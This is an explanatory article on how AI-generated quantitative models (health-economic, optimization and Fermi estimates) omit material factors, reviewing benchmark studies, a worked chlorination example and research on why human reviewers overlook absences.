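# Detecting omitted factors in AI-generated quantitative models

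## What does it mean for a quantitative model to leave something out?

A quantitative model is a set of formulas that turns known or guessed quantities into an estimate or a recommended decision. Health agencies rely on such models to choose which drugs to pay for, charities to compare programmes, and companies to plan production. Specialists used to spend weeks or months building a model. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write one in minutes from a brief (a written description of the problem).

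An omitted factor is anything that affects the quantity being estimated but is not in the model. It may be a variable, an outcome, a cost, a constraint, an option available to the decision-maker, or a dependence between two things the model includes. Every model should omit almost everything, as an estimate of a vaccination campaign's cost omits the colour of the vans. The concern is material omissions, which are large enough to change the decision the model informs. A model with a material omission still runs and returns a number, and the omission can't be detected from the number alone.

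### From brief to model

A cost-effectiveness analysis compares what an action costs with the good it does, for example in dollars per death averted. Health economists often count the good in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year lived in full health. Many of their models divide patients among a few health states and move them between states year by year. Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues (2026) examined an AI-generated model of this kind in *AI-Driven ISPOR-SMDM Validation of an Excel-Based Cost-Effectiveness Model*. The model covered the drug semaglutide as a treatment for a liver disease. It had seven health states, a 40-year horizon and 1,360 formulas across 13 worksheets, and every formula ran.

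Even a full journal article can leave out numbers needed to reproduce its model. In *Bringing cost-effectiveness models to life*, Hawkins, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5 a published paper on the antidepressant venlafaxine and a one-line request for code that implemented the paper's model. The code ran the first time, but its results did not match the published ones. When the team asked which parameters the paper had not stated, ChatGPT named the relapse rate on placebo, background mortality and the price of the drug. It then worked backwards to plausible values for them, and with those values the results agreed.

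A Fermi estimate is a rougher model that multiplies or adds a few guessed quantities. A standard example estimates the number of piano tuners in a city. QURI, a research group that builds software for such estimates, contrasts a person who answers "5 to 20" because it sounds right with one who sets out the steps, which others can then dispute. Its tool, described in *Introducing Squiggle AI*, has a language model write the steps as a short program. A repair stage repeats until the program runs, which is the only definite test of success at any stage. Two further stages revise the estimates and add documentation as often as the user asks. At release, the tool used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. Most runs took between 20 seconds and 3 minutes, cost $0.10 to $0.35, and produced 100 to 200 lines. QURI warns that the tool "may miss crucial factors".

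One of their sample questions is whether restoring Notre-Dame or donating to the Against Malaria Foundation does more good per dollar. The core calculation takes 12 lines and estimates that donating $1 billion to the malaria charity yields 8 million QALYs, compared with 9,000 for the cathedral. Its makers say it weighs health gains against tourism benefits. A reader who thinks the cathedral also has value for people who never visit would want to check whether the model includes a term for that value.

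An optimization model has decision variables *x* (how much to produce each day), an objective *f(x)* (total cost) and constraints (machine hours, storage). The solver looks for the *x* that minimizes *f(x)* while satisfying the constraints, written as *g(x)* ≤ 0 and *h(x)* = 0. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a brief is turned into a mathematical model and then into solver code, and distinguishes two kinds of error in that process. Syntactic errors stop the code or leave the solver with no feasible answer, while semantic errors produce code that runs and returns a value, but for a different problem from the one the user posed. Most omissions are semantic errors, because a missing constraint rarely makes a program crash.

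A probabilistic model assigns probabilities to several uncertain quantities and the links between them, then updates those probabilities on evidence. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) had a language model build one for each of a set of short stories about sporting events. The language model first translates the observations and questions into formal expressions with placeholders. Next it writes a background text in plain English that names further relevant variables and describes how they behave (for example, stronger athletes tend to row faster), along with a graph of which variables depend on which. It then writes the program, which defines every variable in the background text. At each stage it scores several candidates and keeps the best. The background text therefore determines most of the factors before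 the program is written. Wong and colleagues point out that a finished model supports inferences about the variables it represents but cannot take in considerations outside them.

### An example: chlorinating water

The following case is invented, and its numbers are round so that a reader can follow them by hand. A charity proposes to supply households with chlorine for their drinking water, at $2 per person a year. Of every 1,000 people, 150 are children under five, and these children die at a rate of 8 per 1,000 a year. Full use of chlorine cuts those deaths by 10%. An AI system receives these facts as its brief and returns a model:

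- cost: 1,000 × $2 = $2,000 a year
- deaths averted: 150 × 0.008 × 0.10 = 0.12 a year
- cost per death averted: $2,000 ÷ 0.12 ≈ $16,700

The funder's limit is $20,000 per death averted, so the programme passes.

The arithmetic is right, but it rests on the assumption that every household uses the chlorine. Nobody wrote that assumption down. It is there because the formula has no term for the share of households that use it, and leaving out a multiplier has the same effect as setting it to one (just as leaving out a cost has the same effect as setting it to zero).

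A model can account for a factor without naming it. If the 10% had come from a trial in which some families didn't use the chlorine, that figure would already reflect incomplete use, and a separate term could count it twice. In this example, the 10% is the effect of full use, so the model does leave out incomplete use.

### Four kinds of omission

How hard an omission is to find depends largely on whether the brief or the code contains some trace of the missing factor.

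- A dropped requirement stands in the brief and is missing from the model: the brief calls for exactly two depots, and the model allows at most two.
- An unused quantity has a definition in the model and no effect on the result: the input sheet lists the share of patients who stop treatment each year, and no formula refers to it.
- An absent factor appears in neither the brief nor the model: household use, in the chlorination case.
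- An ignored dependence is a missing link between factors that are both present: the model treats heart disease and stroke as unrelated.

Dropped requirements have drawn the most attention in optimization, where *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the brief, the mathematical model and the solver code with one another. A requirement can be lost when the brief is turned into mathematics or when the mathematics is turned into code. For example, the mathematics may say "at most two" where the brief says "exactly two", or the code may leave out a constraint that the mathematics contains. Li and colleagues also explain why a correct answer does little to show that a model is complete. Suppose a warehouse holds 500 pallets and this week's best plan needs 300. A model without the storage limit gives the same plan as a model with it until demand rises enough for the limit to matter.

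The semaglutide model contained a real example of an unused quantity. Chhatwal and colleagues report that the model defined a 12% annual discontinuation rate but never applied it, so its results assumed that no patient ever stopped taking the drug. A human reader can easily miss this gap, because seeing 12% on the input sheet reasonably suggests that the model accounts for discontinuation. The same model had no health state for liver transplantation. If its brief didn't mention transplants either, they were an absent factor.

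Absent factors are the hardest of the four, because there is no document to compare the model with. *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) describes a user who asks for the cheapest production plan without mentioning what overtime costs, perhaps not realizing that it changes the problem. The AI system may then fail, silently use a default, or guess. If it guesses, the model at least includes overtime, though the figure may be wrong. The paper's own system addresses such cases by looking for numbers in the generated code that the brief does not support and asking the user about them. If the generated model leaves out overtime entirely, there is no overtime figure for the system to find.

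For the same reason, reproducing a brief accurately does not show that the brief was complete. Amdahl and Grindley (2026), in *Rapid and High-Fidelity Replication of Economic Models*, had an AI tool rebuild seven cost-effectiveness models from text prompts containing the minimum information needed. On average, total QALYs and life-years were within 0.1% of the originals, and total costs were within 0.6%. These results are impressive, but they measure how accurately the tool transcribed the models. An AI system that reproduced the chlorination brief exactly would still report $16,700.

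Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012) give the clearest case of ignored dependence in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*. They studied a simplified version of a British model of exercise on prescription, which counted benefits through coronary heart disease, stroke and diabetes. The model computed the chance of avoiding all three as (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃), which is correct only if the diseases occur independently. If each disease has a 10% risk, this formula gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73% of people staying healthy, but the figure would be 90% if the same people always got all three. An auditor who only checked that each disease was in the model would miss the omitted dependence.

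### Oversight and simplification

An omission is a simplification if the model's builder considered it and chose it, and an oversight if the builder would have fixed it on noticing it. In interviews for *Avoiding and identifying errors in health technology assessment models* (Chilcott, Tappenden and colleagues, 2010), twelve professional modellers generally agreed that errors are unintended.

Interviewees disagreed about when a simplifying assumption becomes an error. One view was that an assumption is not an error as long as the modeller explains it. One interviewee said that "one man's assumption is another man's error", and would ask whether a choice rested on evidence or on convenience. Another thought that even an unreasonable assumption is not an error if the modeller made it deliberately. It was also suggested that an assumption becomes an error when the decision-maker who must act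 on the model cannot support it.

The last view seems the most useful for an auditor. The builder's intention does not determine whether the answer is safe to use, because a deliberate simplification can be material and an oversight can be harmless. Intention does affect the auditor's work, since a stated simplification can be disputed directly, while an oversight must first be discovered. Suppose the chlorination model had come with a note that a device at the well doses all the water automatically. The assumption of full use would then be a stated simplification, and the funder could send someone to check the well.

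AI systems also simplify in this sense. Veljanoska and Szende (2025), in *Exploring LLMs in the Conceptual and Functional Construction of Health Economic Models*, asked ChatGPT-4 to design a model of diagnostic tests for Alzheimer's disease. One version included a decision point for amyloid status (whether the patient has the protein deposits typical of the disease). ChatGPT-4 did not keep it, citing limited biomarker data and a simpler structure. An auditor only needs to check whether a reason was recorded when the factor was left out, and can set aside whether a language model intends anything. A reason the AI system gives later, when asked, is weaker evidence, because the system can write a plausible defence of an omission it never considered.

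Professional guidance offers less help here than one might expect. Chilcott and colleagues note that checklists for appraising models tell the reviewer to confirm that all important factors are included and do not explain how to determine which factors those are. Yet this was the part of the work that the interviewees worried about. Of their 226 comments on types of error, about 70% concerned the definition of the problem, the structure of the model or the use of evidence, and 17% concerned its implementation. (These are shares of what modellers talked about, which may differ from the shares of errors they make.)

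### Parameter and structural uncertainty

The uncertainty range that analysts report with a result usually reflects parameter uncertainty (doubt about the numbers that go into the model). Even a wide range can miss structural uncertainty (doubt about which factors and relations the model should contain). The *Systematic review of economic evaluations of aromatase inhibitors* assessed models of a class of breast cancer drugs. In such models, for example, how often the cancer returns is a parameter, while whether the drugs' side effects can cause death is part of the structure.

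The standard way to handle parameter uncertainty in health economics is probabilistic sensitivity analysis. The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, draws a value for each at random, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the answer varies because of uncertainty in the inputs. AI systems now produce this analysis too. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Automated Health Economic Model Development* (Patel and Cook, 2026) tested a system that writes the model from a sheet of parameters and generates the sensitivity analyses along with it.

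An analyst applying this procedure to the chlorination model might let the death rate range from 6 to 10 per 1,000 and the reduction in deaths from 8% to 12%, treating the two as independent and all values in each range as equally likely. The cost per death averted then ranges from about $11,100 to $27,800. About 80% of the random draws fall below the funder's limit of $20,000, and a funder might well accept those odds.

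Now suppose that only half of the households use the chlorine, and that this halves the benefit. Every result doubles, so the range becomes $22,200 to $55,600 and no draw falls below the limit. The random draws could not have revealed this, because they all used the same formula, which has no term for use. Ten million draws would only have given a more precise estimate of the same 80%. Sampling varies only the factors included in the model, and leaving a factor out fixes it at an implied value, which here is use by every household.

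Strong and colleagues write the true value of a quantity as *Z* = *f(X)* + *δ*, where *f(X)* is what the model would return if all its inputs *X* were correct, and the discrepancy term *δ* is the error that remains because of the model's structure. Probabilistic sensitivity analysis varies *X* and leaves *δ* at zero. In their exercise model, 100,000 such runs gave a probability of 0.77 that the programme was cost-effective. They then went through the model piece by piece, added 48 discrepancy terms where they judged that the structure might be wrong, and ran it again. The probability fell to 0.66, and the 95% interval for the net benefit per person widened from between −£315 and £1,002 to between −£886 and £1,444.

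Those figures depend on the team's judgement that each error is typically 5% of the quantity concerned. The team also gave the errors an average of zero, so the mean benefit stayed at £247. Many real omissions bias the result in one direction. Incomplete use of chlorine, for example, can only reduce the number of deaths averted, and an error term centred on zero would not reflect that.

Some analysts have concluded that an incomplete statement of uncertainty is worse than none. *Strategies to identify individuals with monogenic diabetes*, an economic evaluation of ways to find people with a rare inherited form of the disease, dropped a planned probabilistic analysis on the grounds that it could not fully capture important structural uncertainties and so would have been misleading. It varied inputs and assumptions one at a time instead. This avoids a falsely precise probability, but it is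 no better than a probabilistic analysis at including a factor that nobody has thought of.

Once somebody does think of the missing factor, adding it to the model turns uncertainty about structure into uncertainty about a number. For example, the model can multiply the deaths averted by *u*, the share of households that use the chlorine, and a survey could reduce the uncertainty about *u*. Strong and colleagues describe this as transferring uncertainty from structure to inputs, and they consider it worthwhile even when the total does not shrink, because input uncertainty is generally easier to manage. However, adding *u* can introduce a new omission. If the families whose children are most likely to die are also the least likely to use the chlorine, an average value of *u* will overstate the deaths averted, because the model ignores this dependence.

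## What do AI-generated models leave out, and how often?

Omissions are easiest to count in optimization, because test problems usually come with a reference model, and a checker can look for each of its constraints in the AI's model. Health economists mostly report how far a rebuilt model's totals differ from the published ones, which mixes omissions with other differences. There is almost no record of omissions in Fermi estimates. Newer versions of most of the AI systems in these tests have since been released, so current systems may well leave out less.

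### Optimization models

Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, scored AI-generated models with two measures:

- Constraint precision is the number of correct constraints divided by the number of constraints generated.
- Constraint recall is the number of correct constraints divided by the number in the reference model.

Omitting a constraint lowers a generated model's recall, and adding one that doesn't belong lowers its precision. In one trial, a language model had to assign aircraft to routes at the lowest cost. The reference model had four constraints. The generated model included the two on aircraft availability and demand, but omitted the capacity limit and the rule that certain variables must be 0 or 1. It also added an unnecessary constraint against negative numbers. Its precision was therefore 2/3 and its recall 2/4, yet its solution matched the true optimum.

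The main experiment gave GPT-5 and two small open models four textbook problems, each with six differently worded prompts. This table shows the lowest and highest constraint recall over the six prompts:

| Problem | GPT-5 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a knapsack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Assigning aircraft to routes | 1.00 | 0.66–1.00 | 0.33–1.00 |
| Planning a cheap diet | 0.40–1.00 | 0.80–1.00 | 0.80–1.00 |
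| Scheduling aircraft landings | 0.75–1.00 | 0.50–1.00 | 0.50–1.00 |

Of the 72 generated models, 23 lacked at least one constraint, and 12 of those 23 still gave the correct optimal value. GPT-5 produced five of the incomplete models, and its answer was correct all five times. The worst of the five was a diet model with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.40, so everything in it was right and three-fifths of the constraints were missing. (Refai and Ahmed describe GPT-5's scores on this problem as consistently perfect, which their own results contradict.)

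Some of these omissions are harmless. DeepSeek's diet models often lacked the rule that nobody can eat a negative amount of food, but many solvers apply that rule by default. The omission in the landing problem is more worrying, because GPT-5 only partly enforced the minimum separation between aircraft under four of the six prompts. It included every constraint when prompted to write three versions and pick the best, or to build the model in stages. A user who got the incomplete version would have had no sign that a different prompt would have fixed it.

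Four textbook problems are a small sample, and AI systems do much worse on harder ones. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 190 retail stocking problems for *ReLoop*, most with 10 to 30 interacting constraints. For example, a shop has to order early enough for stock to arrive on time, but not so early that it expires. One system's code ran and returned a feasible plan for 91.1% of the problems but was correct for only one (0.5%). The strongest system got 22.6% right, or 31.1% with a staged prompt and automatic tests.

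In *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote a brief for each of 223 real industrial models. These models can have a million variables, while older test problems typically have tens. The team tested general systems, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and smaller ones trained specially for optimization. Accuracy across the group was about 94% on the easiest older benchmark and 22% on the industrial problems. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026) notes that the specially trained systems scored between 0 and 5.5% on the industrial problems.

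These scores count other errors, such as a wrong sign, along with missing constraints, so they are not omission rates. Constraints do seem to be the main difficulty, though. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-Engine*, found that accuracy held up when they reworded a familiar problem or changed its objective, but dropped substantially when they added even a simple constraint. They suspect that language models rely on the textbook versions of problems that are common in their training data. If so, a generated model is most likely to omit what is specific to the user's situation. Consistent with this explanation, a survey, *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), ranks missing or incorrect constraints first among errors, especially constraints that depend on unstated knowledge of the field. Li and colleagues, who built the AI auditors of OptArgus, give examples such as default business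 rules, items that a plan must include, and starting conditions.

### Why a correct answer can hide a missing constraint

Let *F* be the set of plans that satisfy every constraint, and *F′* the set of plans that satisfy the constraints remaining when the model leaves one out. Every plan in *F* is also in *F′*, so the lowest cost over *F′* can't be higher than the lowest cost over *F*. If a cheapest plan in *F′* is also in *F*, the two costs are equal and the omission doesn't affect the optimal value.

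The warehouse was such a case, because its best plan needed less than its storage limit. A benchmark problem normally has only one set of numbers, so a model can get full marks on it and still produce an impossible plan when the numbers change.

A correct model can also get a failing score when the benchmark's own answer is wrong, as Li and Hai (2026) point out in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*.

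Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, avoided the problem by comparing the sets of permitted plans directly. They gave 3,034 problems to six sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from 2024, and collected both the written mathematics and the solver code. A logic solver then searched for plans that one version allowed and the other ruled out. The solver could settle every constraint in 951 cases, and in 415 of these (44%) the code omitted at least one restriction that the mathematics contained. The 44% is not a general omission rate, because the mathematics and the code matched exactly in 7,867 of the 18,204 outputs.

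Mismatches between the mathematics and the code became rarer as the models grew, from 33.2% of problems for the smallest version to 3.4% for the largest. Yet the largest version answered only about 48% of the problems correctly, and missing or broken code explains only part of the shortfall. If the mathematics and code agree, no constraint was lost between them, but Zhang and colleagues note that both can still lack the same requirement from the brief.

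### Health economic models

NICE, the agency that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, tested whether AI could reconstruct one of its models (NICE, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling*, 2025). The model came from a guideline on medicines that can cause dependence or withdrawal symptoms. Estima Scientific, a partner firm, used the published analysis to write a high-level outline and a spreadsheet of inputs. Its AI tool then built the model in small pieces, running and checking each piece as it went.

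Total costs and QALYs differed from the original by 23% when the tool used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and by 37% when it used the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7. The tool failed to produce a working model with GPT-4o. A person who checked all 1,500 lines of code found three errors. Estima attributed most of the deviation to differences in assumptions and modelling approach, and less of it to coding errors. The conclusion about cost-effectiveness did not change, but NICE warns that deviations of this size could matter in another case.

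It is hard to say how much of the 23% or 37% comes from omissions, because Estima both built the tool and made the diagnosis, and NICE does not list the assumptions that differed. Still, the diagnosis is plausible. Amdahl and Grindley's replicas were within 1% of the originals, and the prompts for them contained all the information needed. A high-level outline leaves more for the builder to decide, and an AI system can decide differently from the original team even when its code has no errors.

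A second partner, Value Analytics Labs, rebuilt an American model of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab with its own tool, ValueGen.AI. The rebuilt model estimated a cost of $360,000 per QALY, 53% above the published $236,000. NICE thinks the estimates probably differ because the two models started from different costs for each age group.

Gupta, van Rensburg and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Generative AI (Claude-in-Excel Add-in)*, tested a newer product by giving Claude four published papers with their supplements and a fixed prompt, and having it build each model three times. Claude extracted more than 90% of the inputs accurately. Its structural choices were less reliable, and it applied features such as discounting (giving less weight to later costs and benefits) inconsistently. Even after further prompting, the accuracy of the results reached at most 66% for incremental QALYs, the extra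 QALYs that a new treatment provides. An experienced modeller needed four to eight hours per model from start to finish.

The gap between 90% and 66% suggests that checking inputs against the source paper is a weak test of the finished model. A spreadsheet can contain every number in the paper and still lack a step that uses one of them. The semaglutide model, for example, included the discontinuation rate but lacked a step that used it. Claude also pointed out, without being asked, information missing from the papers.

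All of these tests supplied the factors. Samur, Ayer and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose vs HEOR-Specific Generative AI in Rare Disease Modeling*, came closer to testing whether AI systems choose the right ones. They gave three systems the same prompt, which asked for the design of a model of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that progressively weakens the muscles. Their comparison found large differences:

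- Gemini 3 Flash proposed a simple sequence of health states. It had no structured module for the side effects of treatment and no plan for handling uncertainty, and it barely covered the lungs and heart, whose failure is the usual cause of death.
- ChatGPT 5.2 included the main stages of the disease and detailed costs, including the burden on carers. It gave no sources and no targets against which to validate the model.
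- ValueGen.AI covered the same stages and costs, cited more than 20 sources, and specified how to test uncertainty and how long the effect of gene therapy might last.

The ranking deserves some caution because the comparison was qualitative and four of the five authors work for Value Analytics Labs, which makes ValueGen.AI. The missing side-effects module is easier to verify than the ranking. It is a serious omission because a model without one treats every drug as free of side effects, which favours the more toxic drug.

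One system can also give very different designs from one run to the next. In *Can Large Language Models Generate Conceptual Health Economic Models?*, Chhatwal, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked Bing Chat and ChatGPT-4 to design a hepatitis C model, and the number of health states ranged from 5 to 11. Both systems are now old, but an auditor can still use this kind of variation to look for omissions. A state that appears in one design but not in another may have been omitted, although the shorter design may have merged two states.

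### Fermi estimates

QURI, which makes Squiggle AI, has not measured the tool's error rate, partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most things people ask it to estimate. QURI says the outputs are often highly overconfident and often leave out important considerations. It advises against trusting the default assumptions and suggests generating two to four versions of each model, because separate runs often reach very different results.

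When a figure in a model is a direct guess, a reader can't tell which benefits it covers, so an omission can go unnoticed. In one of their examples, a user asked about the European rule that caps must stay attached to plastic bottles, and mentioned protecting sea life as one of its aims. Two runs with background research both gave a cost of about €5.1 billion and a gain of 30 to 3,000 QALYs. A developer of the tool found the QALY figure the most suspect part. In both models, it was a direct guess instead of a calculation from smaller parts, and the range looked far too narrow if it was supposed to include sea life.

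Later studies have measured this overconfidence. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked several language models for ranges that should contain the true answer to a Fermi question 99% of the time. On average, the ranges contained it 65% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more general questions and found that they were still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

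Missing factors could explain part of this, since a range calculated without an uncertain factor will often be too narrow. Epstein and colleagues explain it differently: the models neglect the extremes of their own probability distributions. The team raised coverage to 99% by statistically adjusting the ranges. The adjusted ranges reflect the uncertainty better, but the adjustment doesn't identify which factors an estimate lacks.

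Running several models may help less than QURI's advice suggests. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models share errors on the same Fermi questions, which limits the benefit of combining their answers. One of its prompts has a model recheck its own estimate for a wrong unit, a lost power of ten, an arithmetic slip or a badly estimated factor, but not for a missing one. If every model omits the same factor, averaging their answers will not correct the omission.

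### Copying factors and choosing them

A replication study tests only whether an AI system copies the factors it receives, and it can even penalize a better choice. If the published model ignores side effects, a replica that adds them scores worse. Optimization benchmarks have much the same limitation. Lian and colleagues put every parameter into the brief, and Li, Lu and colleagues wrote their briefs from finished models and checked that each brief fully specified its model. Such tests can reveal dropped requirements but reveal little about factors absent from the brief, because the brief is supposed to describe everything in the reference model.

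Few studies test AI systems' choice of factors. *Generative AI in Health Economic Modelling* (Imre, Németh and colleagues, 2026) searched for peer-reviewed uses of generative AI in the field and found five, all proofs of concept with GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5. Only one dealt with designing a model. The Duchenne and hepatitis C comparisons are conference abstracts, and neither reports what share of the important factors the AI systems missed.

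None of these studies gave human modellers the same briefs, so they can't show whether people would have left out more or less. Most of them treat a human-built model as complete and count departures from it as errors. But Li, Lu and colleagues cite later reviews of widely used optimization benchmarks that found constraints missing from the reference models. An AI system that included one of those constraints could lose marks for it.

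## Why do reviewers overlook what is absent?

People wrote the reference models with missing constraints, and other people used them as answer keys. Careful reading does little to catch such omissions, because a reader checks what is on the page. Someone reviewing the chlorination model can confirm every number in it and never think of household use.

### A diagram with branches missing

The classic experiment on overlooked omissions used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published it in 1978 and describe it in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They showed students a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh category, "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting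 failures each category caused.

One group of 93 students saw the full tree. Two other groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with only three of the six branches, plus "all other problems". Every version carried a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

With the full tree, students attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief together, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students who never saw those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems". They put 14.0%. The team repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average:

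| Group | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" if people had fully adjusted | "Other" in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing probability went to the branches that people could still see. In the first student group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

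Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the deletions as the students, but I think their figures show a little more difference between the groups. On the same tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the probability they should have moved, and the students about 16%. The groups of mechanics were small (13 and 16 people), but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, likewise reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

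The "fully adjusted" figures come from other people's guesses, not from records of real breakdowns, so the experiment shows that the groups were inconsistent with each other but not which group was closer to the truth. The full tree may also have drawn too much attention to its own branches. Either way, people's estimates of how much a diagram left out depended heavily on what it included.

There are competing explanations for this, and Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider three:

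- Availability: people judge a cause to be common if it comes to mind easily, and a cause that isn't on the page comes to mind less easily.
- Ambiguity: the branches have vague edges, so someone who thinks of a corroded starter cable may count it under "battery".
- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes, which leaves little for "other".

Ambiguity is probably not the only reason. Someone who puts a cause under the wrong branch still counts it, so the total should stay the same. But in a second experiment by Slovic and colleagues, people who saw a shortened tree judged the overall chance of a starting failure to be lower than people who saw the full tree did. The warning about incomplete categories is only weak evidence against the credibility explanation, because an incomplete list can still contain the main causes. An auditor would struggle to justify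 trusting the builder in this way when the builder is an AI system, because such systems have dropped many constraints in tests.

### What people forget about their own goals

A reviewer might try to avoid the model's influence by thinking the problem through independently. Experiments on decision-making suggest that this is harder than it sounds, even when people are considering what they themselves want, which they should know better than anyone.

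Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked those relevant to them, and matched these to what they had written. The 62 students who completed the task ticked 13.6 objectives on average. They had written down only 6.0 of these and recognized the other 7.6 only when they saw the list.

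More time didn't solve the problem. In another of the experiments, 28 students looking for a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people. They still failed to list more than half of the objectives they later ticked.

The forgotten objectives seemed to matter to the students, which suggests that they weren't just ticking items because the list was long. When Bond and colleagues had the internship students rate each objective from 1 to 9 several days later, the forgotten objectives averaged 6.8, the ones they had listed averaged 7.4, and a comparison objective that few students had ticked averaged 4.7. In a third group, of executives studying part-time, 35% had failed to list the objective they ranked first a week later, compared with 10% in the first group, which did the ranking straight away. Laziness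 doesn't seem to explain the results either, since the students who wrote the shortest lists didn't go on to recognize more objectives than the others.

I would be careful with the headline figure of about half, because it depends on how finely the master list is divided. A list that split "career prospects" into five items would make people look more forgetful. The ratings and rankings are less affected by this problem, and they are the more worrying result.

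Writing a brief for an AI system is much the same task as the one these students did. If people leave out objectives they would rank near the top, some briefs will lack important factors before the AI system starts work.

People overlook what is absent partly because they think too narrowly. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, sorted the objectives from each of the earlier experiments into four categories. The business-school students listed 2.6 objectives in their best category and 0.6 in their worst, whereas random forgetting would have produced about 1.8 and 1.4. People seem to cover one or two topics fairly well and barely touch others.

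This would explain why some kinds of help work better than others. In a further experiment, business students listed an average of 9.2 objectives without help and 12.7 when they saw category names such as "personal costs" and "professional benefits". Students who instead saw four sample objectives listed about 10.5, after an adjustment for the samples, which was not significantly more than students listed without help.

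A finished model resembles the sample objectives more than the category names, because it shows the reader particular factors without indicating what kinds of factor are missing. This is a reason for reviewers to list the factors they expect before opening the model. The list will be incomplete, but the model won't have influenced it.

### Inspecting spreadsheets

Spreadsheets are closer to what an auditor reads. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students search a spreadsheet with eight deliberate errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors on average, and the groups found 83%.

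These averages combine very different detection rates for different kinds of error. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports that detection came close to 90% only for typing mistakes and wrong cell references in short formulas. It was far lower for omissions, for faulty logic and for slips in long formulas. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) also notes that inspectors in the 1999 experiment detected omissions much less often than other errors.

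In spreadsheet experiments, an omission usually means leaving out a requirement stated in the written problem. Panko points out that omissions in real life also happen because nobody considered the factor. Inspectors would presumably catch fewer of these.

People detect real errors about as well as deliberately planted ones. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), human inspectors found 54 of 97 naturally occurring errors, or 56%. Two error-checking programs were "almost useless" on the same errors. The few they caught were mostly of the kinds that people also find more easily, so the programs did not make up for human weaknesses.

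Such software struggles with omissions because they usually leave nothing in the spreadsheet to check. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) gives the example of a company with ten important costs whose developer forgets one. The spreadsheet is unlikely to contain a blank row for the tenth cost, and the nine rows it does contain may all be correct.

Checking whether the final figure looks reasonable is quick and worth doing, but Panko finds no evidence that it removes many errors. The research he cites suggests that people are poor at recognizing even serious errors this way. The chlorination model's $16,700 per death averted looks reasonable. The builder's confidence is no better a guide. In one experiment Panko describes, the median developer estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% of the developers had made one.

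More readers help. Groups of students found more errors than individuals did, and the difference came from the errors that individuals had the most trouble finding. This is some reason to expect a second or third reader to help with omissions. But the students worked alone before pooling what they found. Three people who read the model together from the start might all go through it in the same way.

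### Language models and deleted text

Language models can read a long document quickly and recall details from anywhere in it. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) used a simple task to test whether models can also find gaps. The researchers deleted about 10% of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. They then gave a language model both the original and the shortened version and asked it to list exactly what was missing.

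A system could get perfect recall by copying out the whole original. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only when both are high. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| System | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
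| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

These are poor results for a task that a short conventional program could do perfectly. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well score higher.

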